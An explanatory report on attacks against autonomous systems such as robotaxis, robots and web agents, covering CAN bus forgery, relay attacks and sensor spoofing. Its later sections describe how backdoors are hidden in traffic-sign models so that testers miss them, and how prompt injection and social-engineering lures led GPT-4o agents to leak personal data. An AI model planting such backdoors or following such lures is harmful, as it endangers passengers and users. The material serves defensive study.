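# Security of autonomous systems across people, software, hardware and society

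## What an autonomous system consists of and where it can be attacked

An autonomous system is a system of software, machines and people that acts with little or no human supervision. This definition follows *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022). Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, uncrewed ships and AI agents with access to a user's accounts. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomous systems as making decisions independently and adapting to unforeseen changes in their surroundings, whereas a conventional automated machine works through a predefined set of tasks. The definition includes people because a driverless car still needs someone to repair it, update it and respond when it gets stuck.

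*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines security as protection against intentional subversion, forced failure and malicious access or use. An attack differs from a breakdown because it is intentional. An attacker is a person or group that tries to make the system do what its operator and users do not want, or to take something from it. Unlike a worn brake pad, an attacker can choose to cause a failure at the worst moment. Attackers also start with different levels of access. A stranger on the pavement has only the access available from the street, while an insider already has a valid login. Hamad and colleagues describe a version of the insider problem among vehicles that share sensor data, in which a malicious vehicle with legitimate credentials can send false readings even over a secure link.

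The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. Software alone makes it large. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines Autoware, an open-source program for driving cars, and counts 786 interfaces through which its parts exchange messages or requests and 1,816 places where a parameter affects its behaviour. These are places an attacker could try, and the count does not show how many of them are vulnerable.

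A barrier is anything that can stop an attack or limit the harm, such as a password check, a locked depot door, or a mechanic who notices an unfamiliar box wired under a seat. The mechanic is a human barrier, a person who is meant to stop an attack by noticing, judging or acting. Layered defence, or defence in depth, puts several barriers in the attacker's way. If two barriers each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a hundred gets through both. If whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, one in ten still gets through. Hamad and colleagues stress that measures at different layers will not be effective unless engineers design them to work together. The layers need not all be technical. SUTD's *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2026) combine defence in depth with staff training and with redundancy in some critical systems.

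### A robotaxi service, part by part

Larkline is an invented company that runs 600 driverless cars in a mid-sized coastal city. A passenger orders a ride by phone, and the fleet server (the company's central computers) picks a car and sends it a route. The car finds its way with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite navigation, and an onboard computer turns their readings into steering and braking. Occasionally the car meets a situation its software cannot handle, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It then sends a request to remote assistance, a team of fourteen on-duty staff who advise or instruct the cars from a distance. At night the cars return to a depot, where mechanics charge and repair them and the fleet server installs any software updates the developers have finished.

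Larkline owns only part of what it depends on. The city maintains the streets and traffic lights, a telephone company runs the mobile network, regulators issue the permit, and the public has to put up with the cars. Sorted by surface, the service looks like this:

| Surface | Parts of Larkline's service | What Larkline needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Vehicle code, including the AI models that recognise objects and plan a path; the fleet server; the passenger app | Sound decisions in each car; correct updates, routes and commands for all of them |
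| Hardware | Cameras, radar, lidar, navigation receiver, radios, chips, steering and brakes | True readings, and movements that match the commands |
| People | Remote assistance staff, mechanics, developers, passengers, passers-by | Good advice, honest repairs, careful code, ordinary behaviour in and around the cars |
| Society | Roads and signals, mobile networks, suppliers, laws, public opinion | Working infrastructure, sound components, permission to operate, riders |

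This is a working division, not a recognised standard. The simplest rule for borderline cases is to file an attack under the surface the attacker acts on first. Spoofing, which feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, therefore counts as a hardware attack, even though the error then passes into the route-planning code. Talking one mechanic into opening the depot is an attack on people, while a campaign to turn the whole city against the cars is an attack on society. The mobile network consists of hardware and software, but it sits under society because Larkline's engineers can neither inspect nor repair it.

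Suppliers make the boundaries hardest to draw. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes autonomous systems as dependent on a deep supply chain and open-source software that their developers cannot control, so the systems inherit the vulnerabilities of their components. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) puts a single autonomous vehicle at 70 to 100 electronic control units and more than 100 million lines of code, with numerous companies involved. A firm like Larkline would run a great deal of code that its own staff had not written.

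### What changes when nobody is driving

In an ordinary car, the driver can help stop attacks that no engineer anticipated. If a false navigation signal places the car on the wrong road, the driver can look out of the window and see the error. Hamad and colleagues start from the premise that security is particularly critical in autonomous systems because there is no human operator to compensate for a malfunction in real time.

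Hamad and Steinhorst conclude that the vehicle has to detect an attack and respond to it by itself. Companies run security operations centres, where human experts analyse incidents from many vehicles, but a centre needs a stable connection, which the attack may have cut. It also has to process data from every vehicle it serves, and resolving an incident can take days or weeks. They therefore want a local response system in each vehicle, with the centre kept as a further layer. The local system would have to reassess risk as the vehicle's situation changes, since a compromised GPS receiver matters far less in a parked car than on a motorway.

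Removing the driver also removes someone an attacker could distract, threaten or deceive, but other people remain in the system. The "no-human-in-the-loop" paradigm that Hamad and Steinhorst describe fits a single car in the half-second before a crash much better than it fits a working robotaxi service. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (February 2026) that it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compares that number with a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent, and reports that about half the agents are in the Philippines. Larkline has the same ratio of cars to agents.

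These agents advise the car but do not steer it, and only a response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Mostly they answer questions that the car's software sends when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. An attack that gives the software a wrong but plausible picture of the road may therefore trigger no question, leaving the agent no chance to catch it. The *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* from Senator Markey's office, which drew on letters to seven American operators, calls the agents' role in safe operation important and little understood.

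An attacker can overwhelm remote staff as well as deceive them. *Keeping the human element to secure autonomous shipping operations*, a study of planned autonomous vessels on European waterways, lists exhausting human operators as a potential goal of attacks on remote operations. A power cut in San Francisco showed what this might look like, although no attacker was involved. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but they occasionally ask a human for confirmation first. Waymo said that a "concentrated spike" in these requests followed, causing delays that added to the congestion (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

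The burden then fell on people Waymo does not employ. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day and about 60 cars that people had to clear from the road manually. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. Anyone able to deliberately trigger a similar burst of requests could expect to cause a similar queue.

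Automation also changes the scale of failures, because cars running the same code can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. In June 2026 a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis because of one shared fault. Several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Cars in a fleet also share a server, a network and a set of rules for what to do when something breaks. On the evening of 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The police spoke of a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

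The cause of the Wuhan outage is still unclear. Service had partly resumed by August, but the operator had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the outage to a broken link between the cars and the cloud platform, which triggered a rule telling each car to stop where it was. It offers no evidence, so this explanation is best treated as a plausible guess. The same article describes a draft Chinese standard under which a car must cope by itself when communication or remote assistance fails, much as Hamad and Steinhorst recommend for attacks. Nothing in these accounts points to an attack. The outage matters for security because it shows how far a single failure can spread, and an attacker who can cause that failure can affect just as many cars. The shared connection also helps defenders, since an operator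 can use it to send a repair to every car.

### Other ways of dividing the problem

Hamad and colleagues divide an autonomous system into five technical layers. The physical layer includes sensors and radio signals, and the network layer includes the wiring and protocols inside the vehicle. Above these are the software and platform layer, the data layer, and the "system of systems", where vehicles, cloud computers, depots and booking platforms form one service. A separate section covers collaboration between autonomous systems. They also break a robotaxi service into levels of increasing detail. Level 0 is the whole platform. Level 1 separates the vehicle from the backend, the depot infrastructure and the mobility platform. Level 2 divides the vehicle into its operating system, self-driving software and passenger system, and level 3 shows individual functions such as planning and braking.

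This helps engineers because it shows where a remedy has to go. In keyless car entry, for example, a thief can relay the radio exchange between a car and a key that is hundreds of metres away. Encryption does not prevent this, because the thief can pass the messages on without reading them. The remedy is to check the distance between the car and the key at the physical layer.

Hamad and colleagues give people and society no layer of their own, although both recur in the text. They mention unclear responsibilities among the companies behind a robotaxi service, and the need for legislation where competing vehicles share a road. Their chapter on data discusses a breach at Volkswagen's software subsidiary that exposed information on around 800,000 customers. The label "data" fits what leaked but poorly describes how the flaw arose or who found it. Someone had left a debugging feature switched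 on in a live system, although the company had taken part in a security training programme for its developers, and the flaw came to light because a whistleblower went to the press and a group of ethical hackers.

TAS-S, a British research project on the security of autonomous systems, ran at Lancaster and Cranfield universities from 2020 to 2024. Its final report, TAS-S (2024), divides the subject into three environments. Work on the "usage" environment produced formal descriptions of how a system and its surroundings should behave, as well as models of the threats. The "operations" environment covers attacks on a mission and on the control and information it depends on, though the project's web page *Research Strand 2* lists communication instead of information. The "user" environment covers human behaviour and social context. Through workshops, a survey and focus groups, the researchers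 found that people distrusted autonomous systems because of a lack of testing, unpredictable situations such as extreme weather, hacking, malfunction and lost jobs.

TAS-S includes both people and society but groups them together. For Larkline, that would put a remote assistant who takes a fraudulent call in the same group as a city that has lost patience with driverless cars, although the two need quite different defences. TAS-S also defines attack surfaces as "entry points and likelihoods". There is a case for leaving out the likelihood of an attack. Larkline's depot door is an entry point whether or not anyone currently wants to break in, and a list that shrank whenever attackers lost interest would be hard to maintain.

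Narrower schemes state what they exclude. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a classification of weaknesses in driving software, leaves out sensor spoofing, hardware attacks and supply-chain compromise. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) excludes purely physical attacks because they can affect any conventional car. These limits are reasonable for a single study, but attackers can still use the excluded methods, and an operator who relied on either scheme alone would have nobody assigned to defend against them. *Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet* (2021) likewise argues that examining a technical system from every side is not enough, because whether its security measures work also depends on the users.

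Abeywickrama and colleagues take the argument furthest by applying it to the specifications engineers write before they build a system. A specification is a definitive description of a system that others can use to develop or check it. Technical security is suited to this because its terms are fairly precise and measurable. They hold that security also needs a social specification, which captures the public's beliefs, desires, fears and even misinformation about the system. Their example is pedestrians crossing a street among automated vehicles, who are in some sense users of those vehicles even though they never signed up to be.

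Abeywickrama and colleagues write that one can be assured a system is secure only if one trusts it. This part of their reasoning is shaky because it confuses being secure with seeming secure. The public can trust an insecure service or avoid a secure one. The proposal survives this objection because attackers can also damage public trust, as the title of UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) suggests. The harder problem is practical, since Abeywickrama and colleagues pose questions and point to methods of public engagement but offer no finished social specification. They also concede that the shared assumptions such a specification would rest on are difficult to unify.

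Some requirements of this kind could still be concrete. Larkline might promise, and engineers could test, that a passenger in a stopped car can always open the door and reach a human being within one minute, even when the fleet server is down. In Wuhan, one passenger waited in vain for the staff promised on the screen, then pressed the SOS button, reached an employee and got out unaided. Others stayed in their seats because the traffic outside frightened them. Being able to open the door would not have been enough for them, and Larkline's engineers would probably not learn that without asking passengers.

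## Attacks through software: fleet servers, vehicle code and AI models

Every part of an autonomous system depends on software, so a software attack can begin far from the part it eventually affects. For example, an order sent from Larkline's fleet server can apply a vehicle's brakes a few seconds later. Several computers handle the order on the way, and each checks something different.

### From the fleet server to the brakes

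Suppose a Larkline employee orders a car to pull over. The fleet server does not work the brakes itself. It sends the order to the car, where the driving software chooses a place to stop, works out how hard to brake and passes a message to the brake controller over the car's internal network. A software update arrives over the same mobile connection but has a more lasting effect, because it replaces the code that will handle every later order. If Larkline follows good engineering practice, the checks look like this:

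| Step | What the receiving computer checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to fleet server | The login, and whether this employee may give this order | A stolen login, or an intruder already on the server |
| Fleet server to car | Digital certificates that show each end is genuine | The genuine server sends a harmful order |
| Update to onboard computer | The company's digital signature, and a version number that rules out old, flawed releases | The company signed a file that was already harmful |
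| Driving software to gateway (the computer that links the car's internal networks) | Whether this type of message may enter the driving network | A permitted type of message with false content |
| Gateway to brake controller | The message's format, and a checksum that reveals accidental damage | A well-formed message from the wrong sender |

A digital signature is a number that the company computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail.

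Almost all of these checks verify where a message came from or whether it arrived intact, and hardly any test whether the order is sensible. Someone listening in on the mobile network therefore gains nothing, but someone who has taken over the fleet server can send orders that every car accepts as genuine. An intruder who also has the signing key can change the cars' code. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) lists routine updates among the hazards because compromised firmware (the software stored in a device's own chips) can reach large numbers of vehicles at once. Larkline can keep the signing key on a machine that the fleet server cannot reach, require a second employee to approve each release, and send an update to five cars before sending it to 600. An attacker might still deceive one of those employees, or a volunteer who maintains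 open-source code in the update.

Attackers have already targeted the central systems that connect to many vehicles. PCA Cyber Security (2026), a company that sells automotive security, describes a break-in at a telematics provider, which runs the data connection between cars and their owners' phones. Owners could not unlock or start their vehicles through the app for up to two weeks. The provider was Russian, according to SecurityBrief UK. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* counts 494 publicly reported attacks on the connected-vehicle industry in 2025, about 67% of them aimed at telematics and cloud systems. Many attacks never become public, so the true share could differ.

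Two United Nations regulations, R155 and R156, require carmakers to run management systems for cybersecurity and for software updates before a vehicle can gain approval. Their effectiveness is disputed. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who runs the security company Mayhem, told Help Net Security that manufacturers reduce R155 to a written report and still ship software with well-known flaws. His company has an interest in that conclusion, but the complaint can be checked because he names Audi cars sold up to 2024 and an image-handling library called FreeImage.

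### Why the CAN bus cannot tell who sent a message

The last step in the table is weak for historical reasons. Bosch introduced the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, in 1986 so that a car's electronic controllers could share one pair of wires instead of using a separate cable for every connection. Each controller on the bus receives every message. A message starts with an identifier that shows its priority and its subject, such as a wheel speed or a brake request, followed by at most eight bytes of data and a checksum.

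Messages on the vehicle's internal wiring have no field for the sender. The brake controller acts on any brake request with the right identifier, and any device on the same wires can send one. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker can also compute a correct checksum. This simple design made sense when only the carmaker's own parts had access to the wires.

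In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee through Uconnect, its entertainment system, and took control of the steering and brakes, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. An entertainment system has no reason to send driving commands, but the car's controllers could not tell that the commands came from it. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix, TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* reports. The fix blocked the researchers' route into the car but did not change the CAN bus, the network that connects the controllers.

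Engineers can add a message authentication code to each message, a short number that only devices holding a shared secret key can compute. A common full-length code takes 16 bytes, but a classic CAN message has room for only 8 bytes of data, so designers shorten the code or move to a newer bus with longer messages. They also need a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine message and send it again later. *Automotive Cybersecurity*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how the technical constraints of the bus affect such protocols. Even a perfect code shows only that the sender holds the key, so it can't stop false messages from a hijacked driving computer that holds the key too.

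Many carmakers are replacing older internal networks with Ethernet, the technology that links office computers, but this change alone does not secure a car. SecurityBrief UK reports that Ethernet was the most common entry point among the vulnerabilities PCA tracked in early 2026, accounting for 25% of the total.

### Where the reported flaws are

The Jeep attack went through a dashboard unit, but a growing share of reported flaws now lies outside the car. In a study for *Software Quality Journal*, Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers examined 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software. They collected records dated January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database and cross-checked them against other security sources. They sorted the flaws by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which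 each arose, according to TRT Haber. The largest group arose during coding, and the next largest during design.

External applications (phone apps, websites and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the flaws. Software built into the vehicle, such as navigation or keyless entry, came second with 23.5%, as Centrum.cz reports. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* puts the external share at nearly three times that found in earlier research covering 2010 to 2019. Differences in how the two teams defined their categories could distort this comparison, so Basu and colleagues also applied the older study's method to the newer records and still found a rise in the external share.

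Many of the flaws are familiar from ordinary websites. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Another is an unchanged factory password, which Chip.pl also highlights. Severity also seems to have risen. New Atlas reports that 45% of the flaws were high severity and another 16% were critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. Centrum.cz instead gives the 5% and 16% as figures for single years, 2019 and 2023, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

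These are shares of reported flaws, and Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* rightly warns against reading them as a driver's chance of being attacked. Part of the shift may come from where researchers look, since they can test a website from a desk but have to buy or borrow a car. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. The shift towards external applications is still fairly credible, because ThaiCERT's count of attacks shows a similar shift, but it is easy to overstate, since nearly two thirds of the flaws were elsewhere.

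Basu recommends separating driving systems from entertainment and connected services, so that a break-in to one does not give access to the other. The study staged no attack on a car's brakes, so it gives no figure for how many attacks this separation would stop. It did show how flaws can spread through shared code. Five scanning tools found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code) in 20 open-source projects used in automotive software, and some projects shared libraries. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how a compromised component in a self-driving car could pass errors from the code that recognises objects to the code that plans and steers.

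A count of known flaws is a poor guide to how easily someone can break in. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes a scan of the operating systems used in current cars, in which researchers at Télécom SudParis found 1,203 documented flaws in Automotive Grade Linux and eight in the leaner Eclipse S-CORE. The gap is due partly to how much extra software each system includes and partly to how many people have searched it for flaws. The article also describes an attack the team ran against three platforms, aimed at the protocol that a car's programs use to find each other's services. The attack took a service offline on Red Hat's and Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, apparently because Android varies the port numbers that the attack depended on. The team ran these tests in software containers without the manufacturers'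 hardware protections, so a real car might have resisted better.

### A flaw that can spread from robot to robot

Robot makers have repeated some of the car industry's old mistakes. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese maker Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robots accept only encrypted setup messages, but the encryption keys were built into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user and enter a command in place of the Wi-Fi details, which the robot would run with full control over the machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), confirms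 the flaw and attributes it to firmware that the models share.

Encryption failed here for much the same reason as the CAN bus identifier did. Every robot comes with the same secret, so knowing it does not prove who sent a message.

An attack using this flaw can also spread without a fleet server. A compromised robot can look for others within Bluetooth range and take them over, so an attacker who reached one robot could take over a warehouse full of them. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so the chain of infections is a well-founded prediction but has not happened. Makris was particularly worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing one of the affected models.

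The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In the meantime Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Switching off Bluetooth should block this particular attack completely, but he said owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

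### Backdoors in AI models

A correctly signed update can be harmful even if none of its code looks suspicious, because much of a driverless car's behaviour comes from AI models, which developers train on examples instead of programming by hand. Training produces millions of numbers, called weights, and inspecting them does not reveal how the model will respond to every possible picture.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated one in a model that reads traffic signs. The researchers added falsely labelled pictures of signs to the training data, each with a mark about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The trained models then classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. A tester who used only unmarked signs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

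*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) added a second condition in an attack on SuperNets. A SuperNet is one large model that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its weights. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly through a storm and a faster, less accurate one on a clear day. VillainNet confines the backdoor to the subnetworks that the attacker chooses. If the attacker chose the one used in storms, a marked stop sign would fool the car in a storm but not on a clear day.

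The shared weights make it difficult to confine the backdoor to one subnetwork. The team first trained a SuperNet on a standard set of traffic-sign photographs and poisoned it in the ordinary way, with a black square as the trigger. The trigger worked almost every time in almost all subnetworks, so a tester could have found it in nearly any of them. Poisoning only the chosen subnetwork helped a little, but the trigger still worked more than half the time in many others.

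VillainNet trains the chosen subnetwork to misread marked signs while training randomly selected others to read the same signs correctly. The penalty for errors grows with a subnetwork's distance from the target, which the attacker can define by computing effort, structure or shared weights. Computing effort helps an attacker target a driving condition, because it separates the heavy subnetworks used in bad weather from the light ones used in good weather. In the traffic-sign experiment, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in the target and roughly 3% of the time elsewhere, which is about the rate of random guessing. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 96%. In the wider set of experiments, the success rate in the target reached about 99%, as high as for ordinary poisoning.

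Oygenblik and colleagues measure how well the backdoor is hidden by the share of subnetworks in which a tester would notice it. A subnetwork counts as noticeable if the trigger's success rate there is more than two standard deviations above its rate in a clean model. The share was 0.994 for ordinary poisoning and as low as 0.004 for VillainNet. At 0.004, a tester who picks subnetworks at random needs an average of 1/0.004, or 250, tries to find one that reveals the backdoor. The average for the attack as a whole was 66 tries, which multiplies the work of testing by about 66. Even after 250 tries at the 0.004 share, the chance of having found the backdoor is only 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰, or about 63%, and a tester who wants to be 95% sure of finding it needs nearly 750.

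Searching for a backdoor is probably feasible for a company like Larkline, even though a SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. The backdoor is useful only in a subnetwork that the cars will select, and the attacker has to study the selection rules to find one. Larkline also has those rules, so if its cars switch among twelve subnetworks, its engineers can test all twelve, provided that their tools can detect a previously unknown trigger. The method would help less if the cars chose from thousands of subnetworks.

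The attacker also has to get the poisoned weights into the car. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest this could happen through a pretrained model shared between companies, a malicious insider, or malware on the training computers. In each case, Larkline would sign the finished model itself, so the signature check would succeed. The experiments used sets of photographs, so it is unknown how often a marked sign would fool a moving car with several cameras and a map.

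### Prompt injection against web agents and robots

In prompt injection, an attacker places text or images where an AI system will read them and take them for instructions. Unlike planting a backdoor, this doesn't require access to the model before anyone uses it. The attack works because language models receive the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the rules more weight, but no part of the sequence carries reliable proof of who wrote it. Messages to a brake controller on a CAN bus likewise lack reliable proof of who sent them.

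Web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, routinely read text written by strangers. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, WASP, in which malicious prompts succeeded against common web agents between 16% and 86% of the time. This range is so wide that the choice of agent and test can matter more than any average.

A robot that reads signs can be attacked with written instructions, just as a web agent can. If a language model that accepts images helps to steer a delivery robot, a placard that tells robots to turn left becomes part of the model's input, along with the operator's instructions. Unlike a sticker that triggers a backdoor, the placard works through the meaning of its words and doesn't require anyone to tamper with the model. A plain sign classifier is immune to this attack because it can only choose from a fixed list of signs.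 The danger depends on how much the robot's design lets written words influence its movements. One defence is to have the language model describe what it sees while separate code decides where to go. That code accepts only a short list of manoeuvres and checks each against the map. The success rates of attacks on web agents can't be used to estimate how often a placard would work, because a robot has other sensors and different limits on what it can do.

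### Social engineering aimed at a machine

Wu and colleagues then asked whether an agent would fall for the tricks that con artists use on people. In their opening example, an agent has to complete a survey, and a pop-up asks it to verify the user's identity. The agent fills in the personal details and sends them. The page contains no hidden text and no order to ignore earlier instructions. They call this attack AgentBait and describe it as social engineering against a machine.

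The experiment paired each of five kinds of lure with each of four harmful goals. The lures were a trusted name, urgency, the example of others, a reward, and an extra step that seems to belong to the task. The goals were to make the agent grant a permission, download a file, reveal personal details, or reveal sensitive data such as a card number. Wu and colleagues built 500 tasks in settings such as online shopping and job applications, and gave them to five open-source agent frameworks running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and the rate varied little between frameworks, from 62.6% for the best to 72.0% for the worst. Agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant cases and revealed sensitive data in 56.4%.

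GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. The test pages were simplified, but results were broadly similar on copies of 26 real websites. The raw attack success rate was 12.4% lower on those copies, mostly because the agents got lost or crashed on complicated pages. When those failures are excluded, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Some of the evidence supports the comparison with people. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that used a trusted name, the attacks' average success rate fell by 14.3%. An extra step that seemed part of the task was the most effective lure, with a success rate of 76.0%. In a separate test on a course registration form, a line presenting the unsafe step as the way to complete registration raised the success rate to 78.4%.

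But in the same test, agents also took the unsafe step 55.0% of the time on a control form without that line, so most of the failures did not require persuasion.

The agents also made little use of the facts in their instructions. In some tasks the page contradicted one of these facts, such as by misspelling a bank's address. In others the agent simply had no way to verify the page. When the unsafe action clearly went against the user's request, attacks succeeded 53.4% of the time with the contradiction and 55.4% without it. A person who has the bank's real address can compare the two. Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so they have no measurements to support their statement that agents are equally vulnerable. Elsewhere they write that agents have structural flaws rather than psychological weaknesses, which fits their results better.

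The lures are social engineering, but they work mostly because nothing checks who may ask the agent for what. AgentBait also differs little from prompt injection, since in both cases the agent acts on a stranger's text as though the user had written it. Calling it social engineering helps testers, who can try lures from decades of fraud against people. The label is less useful for defence because it suggests warning the agent to be careful, as a company might warn its staff, and warnings did little in this experiment. One framework already had an instruction to stop when an action was harmful, and attacks on it still succeeded 65.6% of the time. Adding safety advice to the agents' prompts was the weakest defence the team compared.

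The paper's own defence, Supervisor, sits between the agent's decision and the browser. At the start of a task, it works out from the user's request which actions and kinds of data the task needs. Before each risky step, it checks that the page agrees with the known facts and that the step stays within those limits, and it blocks the step if either check fails. Supervisor cut successful attacks by 78.1% on average, compared with 63.9% for AGrail, the next best defence. Supervisor added 7.7% to running time and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.7% to 79.0%, while AGrail lowered it to 72.4%.

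About one attack in six still succeeded in a sample of 100 tasks, and changing the language model inside Supervisor made almost no difference. Some of these failures were caused by vague requests, such as "complete the form", which left Supervisor unable to determine which boxes were legitimate. The tests may also have been easier than real use, because the instructions sometimes included a fact that exposed the trick, such as a note that a job application required no sensitive information. Real users seldom add such notes. Supervisor's checks rely on a language model that reads the attacker's page, and Wu and colleagues leave open how well they would work against an attacker who wrote the page with Supervisor in mind.

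## Attacks through hardware: sensors, radio links and components

Encryption and digital signatures protect data only after a device has produced it, but a sensor attack happens before that. Suppose someone shines a laser into one of Larkline's lidar units so that it registers a wall on an empty road. The unit will encrypt and sign the false distance, and every later cryptographic check will pass. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing lidar software, describes such attacks as difficult to detect with standard cybersecurity defences because they manipulate the physical sensing. A defender has to compare the measurement with something the attacker does not control, such as a second sensor or a physical limit like the speed of light.

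### Timing a car key

The relay attack on keyless entry is a simple case, because it works only if the car assumes that any key within radio contact must be nearby. The car can measure the distance instead, by sending a signal, waiting for the key's reply and timing the exchange:

distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The processing time is how long the key takes to answer, and dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by about 15 cm. The signal travels for about 13 nanoseconds in total if the key is two metres away, and 667 if it is 100 metres away. The thief's equipment can only add to that time, because no relay can send a signal faster than light. In *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding*, Rezaee, Singelee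 and Preneel (2020) describe such protocols as setting an upper limit on the distance between two devices, and add that secure versions are hard to build.

Carmakers including BMW, Tesla and NIO have added such a check, according to *UWBAD* (2024). They use ultra-wideband radio, whose very short pulses are easier to time precisely.

The key's processing time is usually much longer than the signal's time in the air, so even a small difference between the key's clock and the car's can distort the measured distance. If the key takes a millisecond to reply and the clocks differ by 20 parts in a million, the timing is off by 20 nanoseconds and the distance by three metres. The subtitle of *Time for Change* (2023), "How Clocks Break UWB Secure Ranging", indicates that an attacker may be able to exploit this error. *Smartphones with UWB* (2023) recommends a longer exchange of messages that cancels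 the clock difference. It also recommends averaging at least ten measurements, because phones sometimes appeared three to five metres closer than they were even without an attack.

The receiver must also determine exactly when a pulse arrived. Because walls and cars reflect radio waves, it looks for the earliest trace of the signal. An attacker can try to create a false trace that is earlier still. *Ghost Peak* (2021) presented practical attacks that shorten the measured distance. In 2023, *Smartphones with UWB* described the only known attack on this type of ranging as hard to control, with a low success rate. An iPhone under attack had reported distances as low as minus two metres. A real distance cannot be negative, so a car can treat such readings as a warning.

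A third weakness appears when the distance measurement is missing. *UWBAD* jammed the ultra-wideband signal of commercial keyless systems, but not the separate radio exchange that proves the key is genuine. A relay attack then worked again within two minutes, possibly because the car kept using an old distance for about that long. A car could refuse to open without a fresh measurement, but then anyone with a jammer could lock the owner out.

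### Leading a navigation receiver off course

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have a published format and carry no proof of origin, so an attacker can imitate them. They are also very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them.

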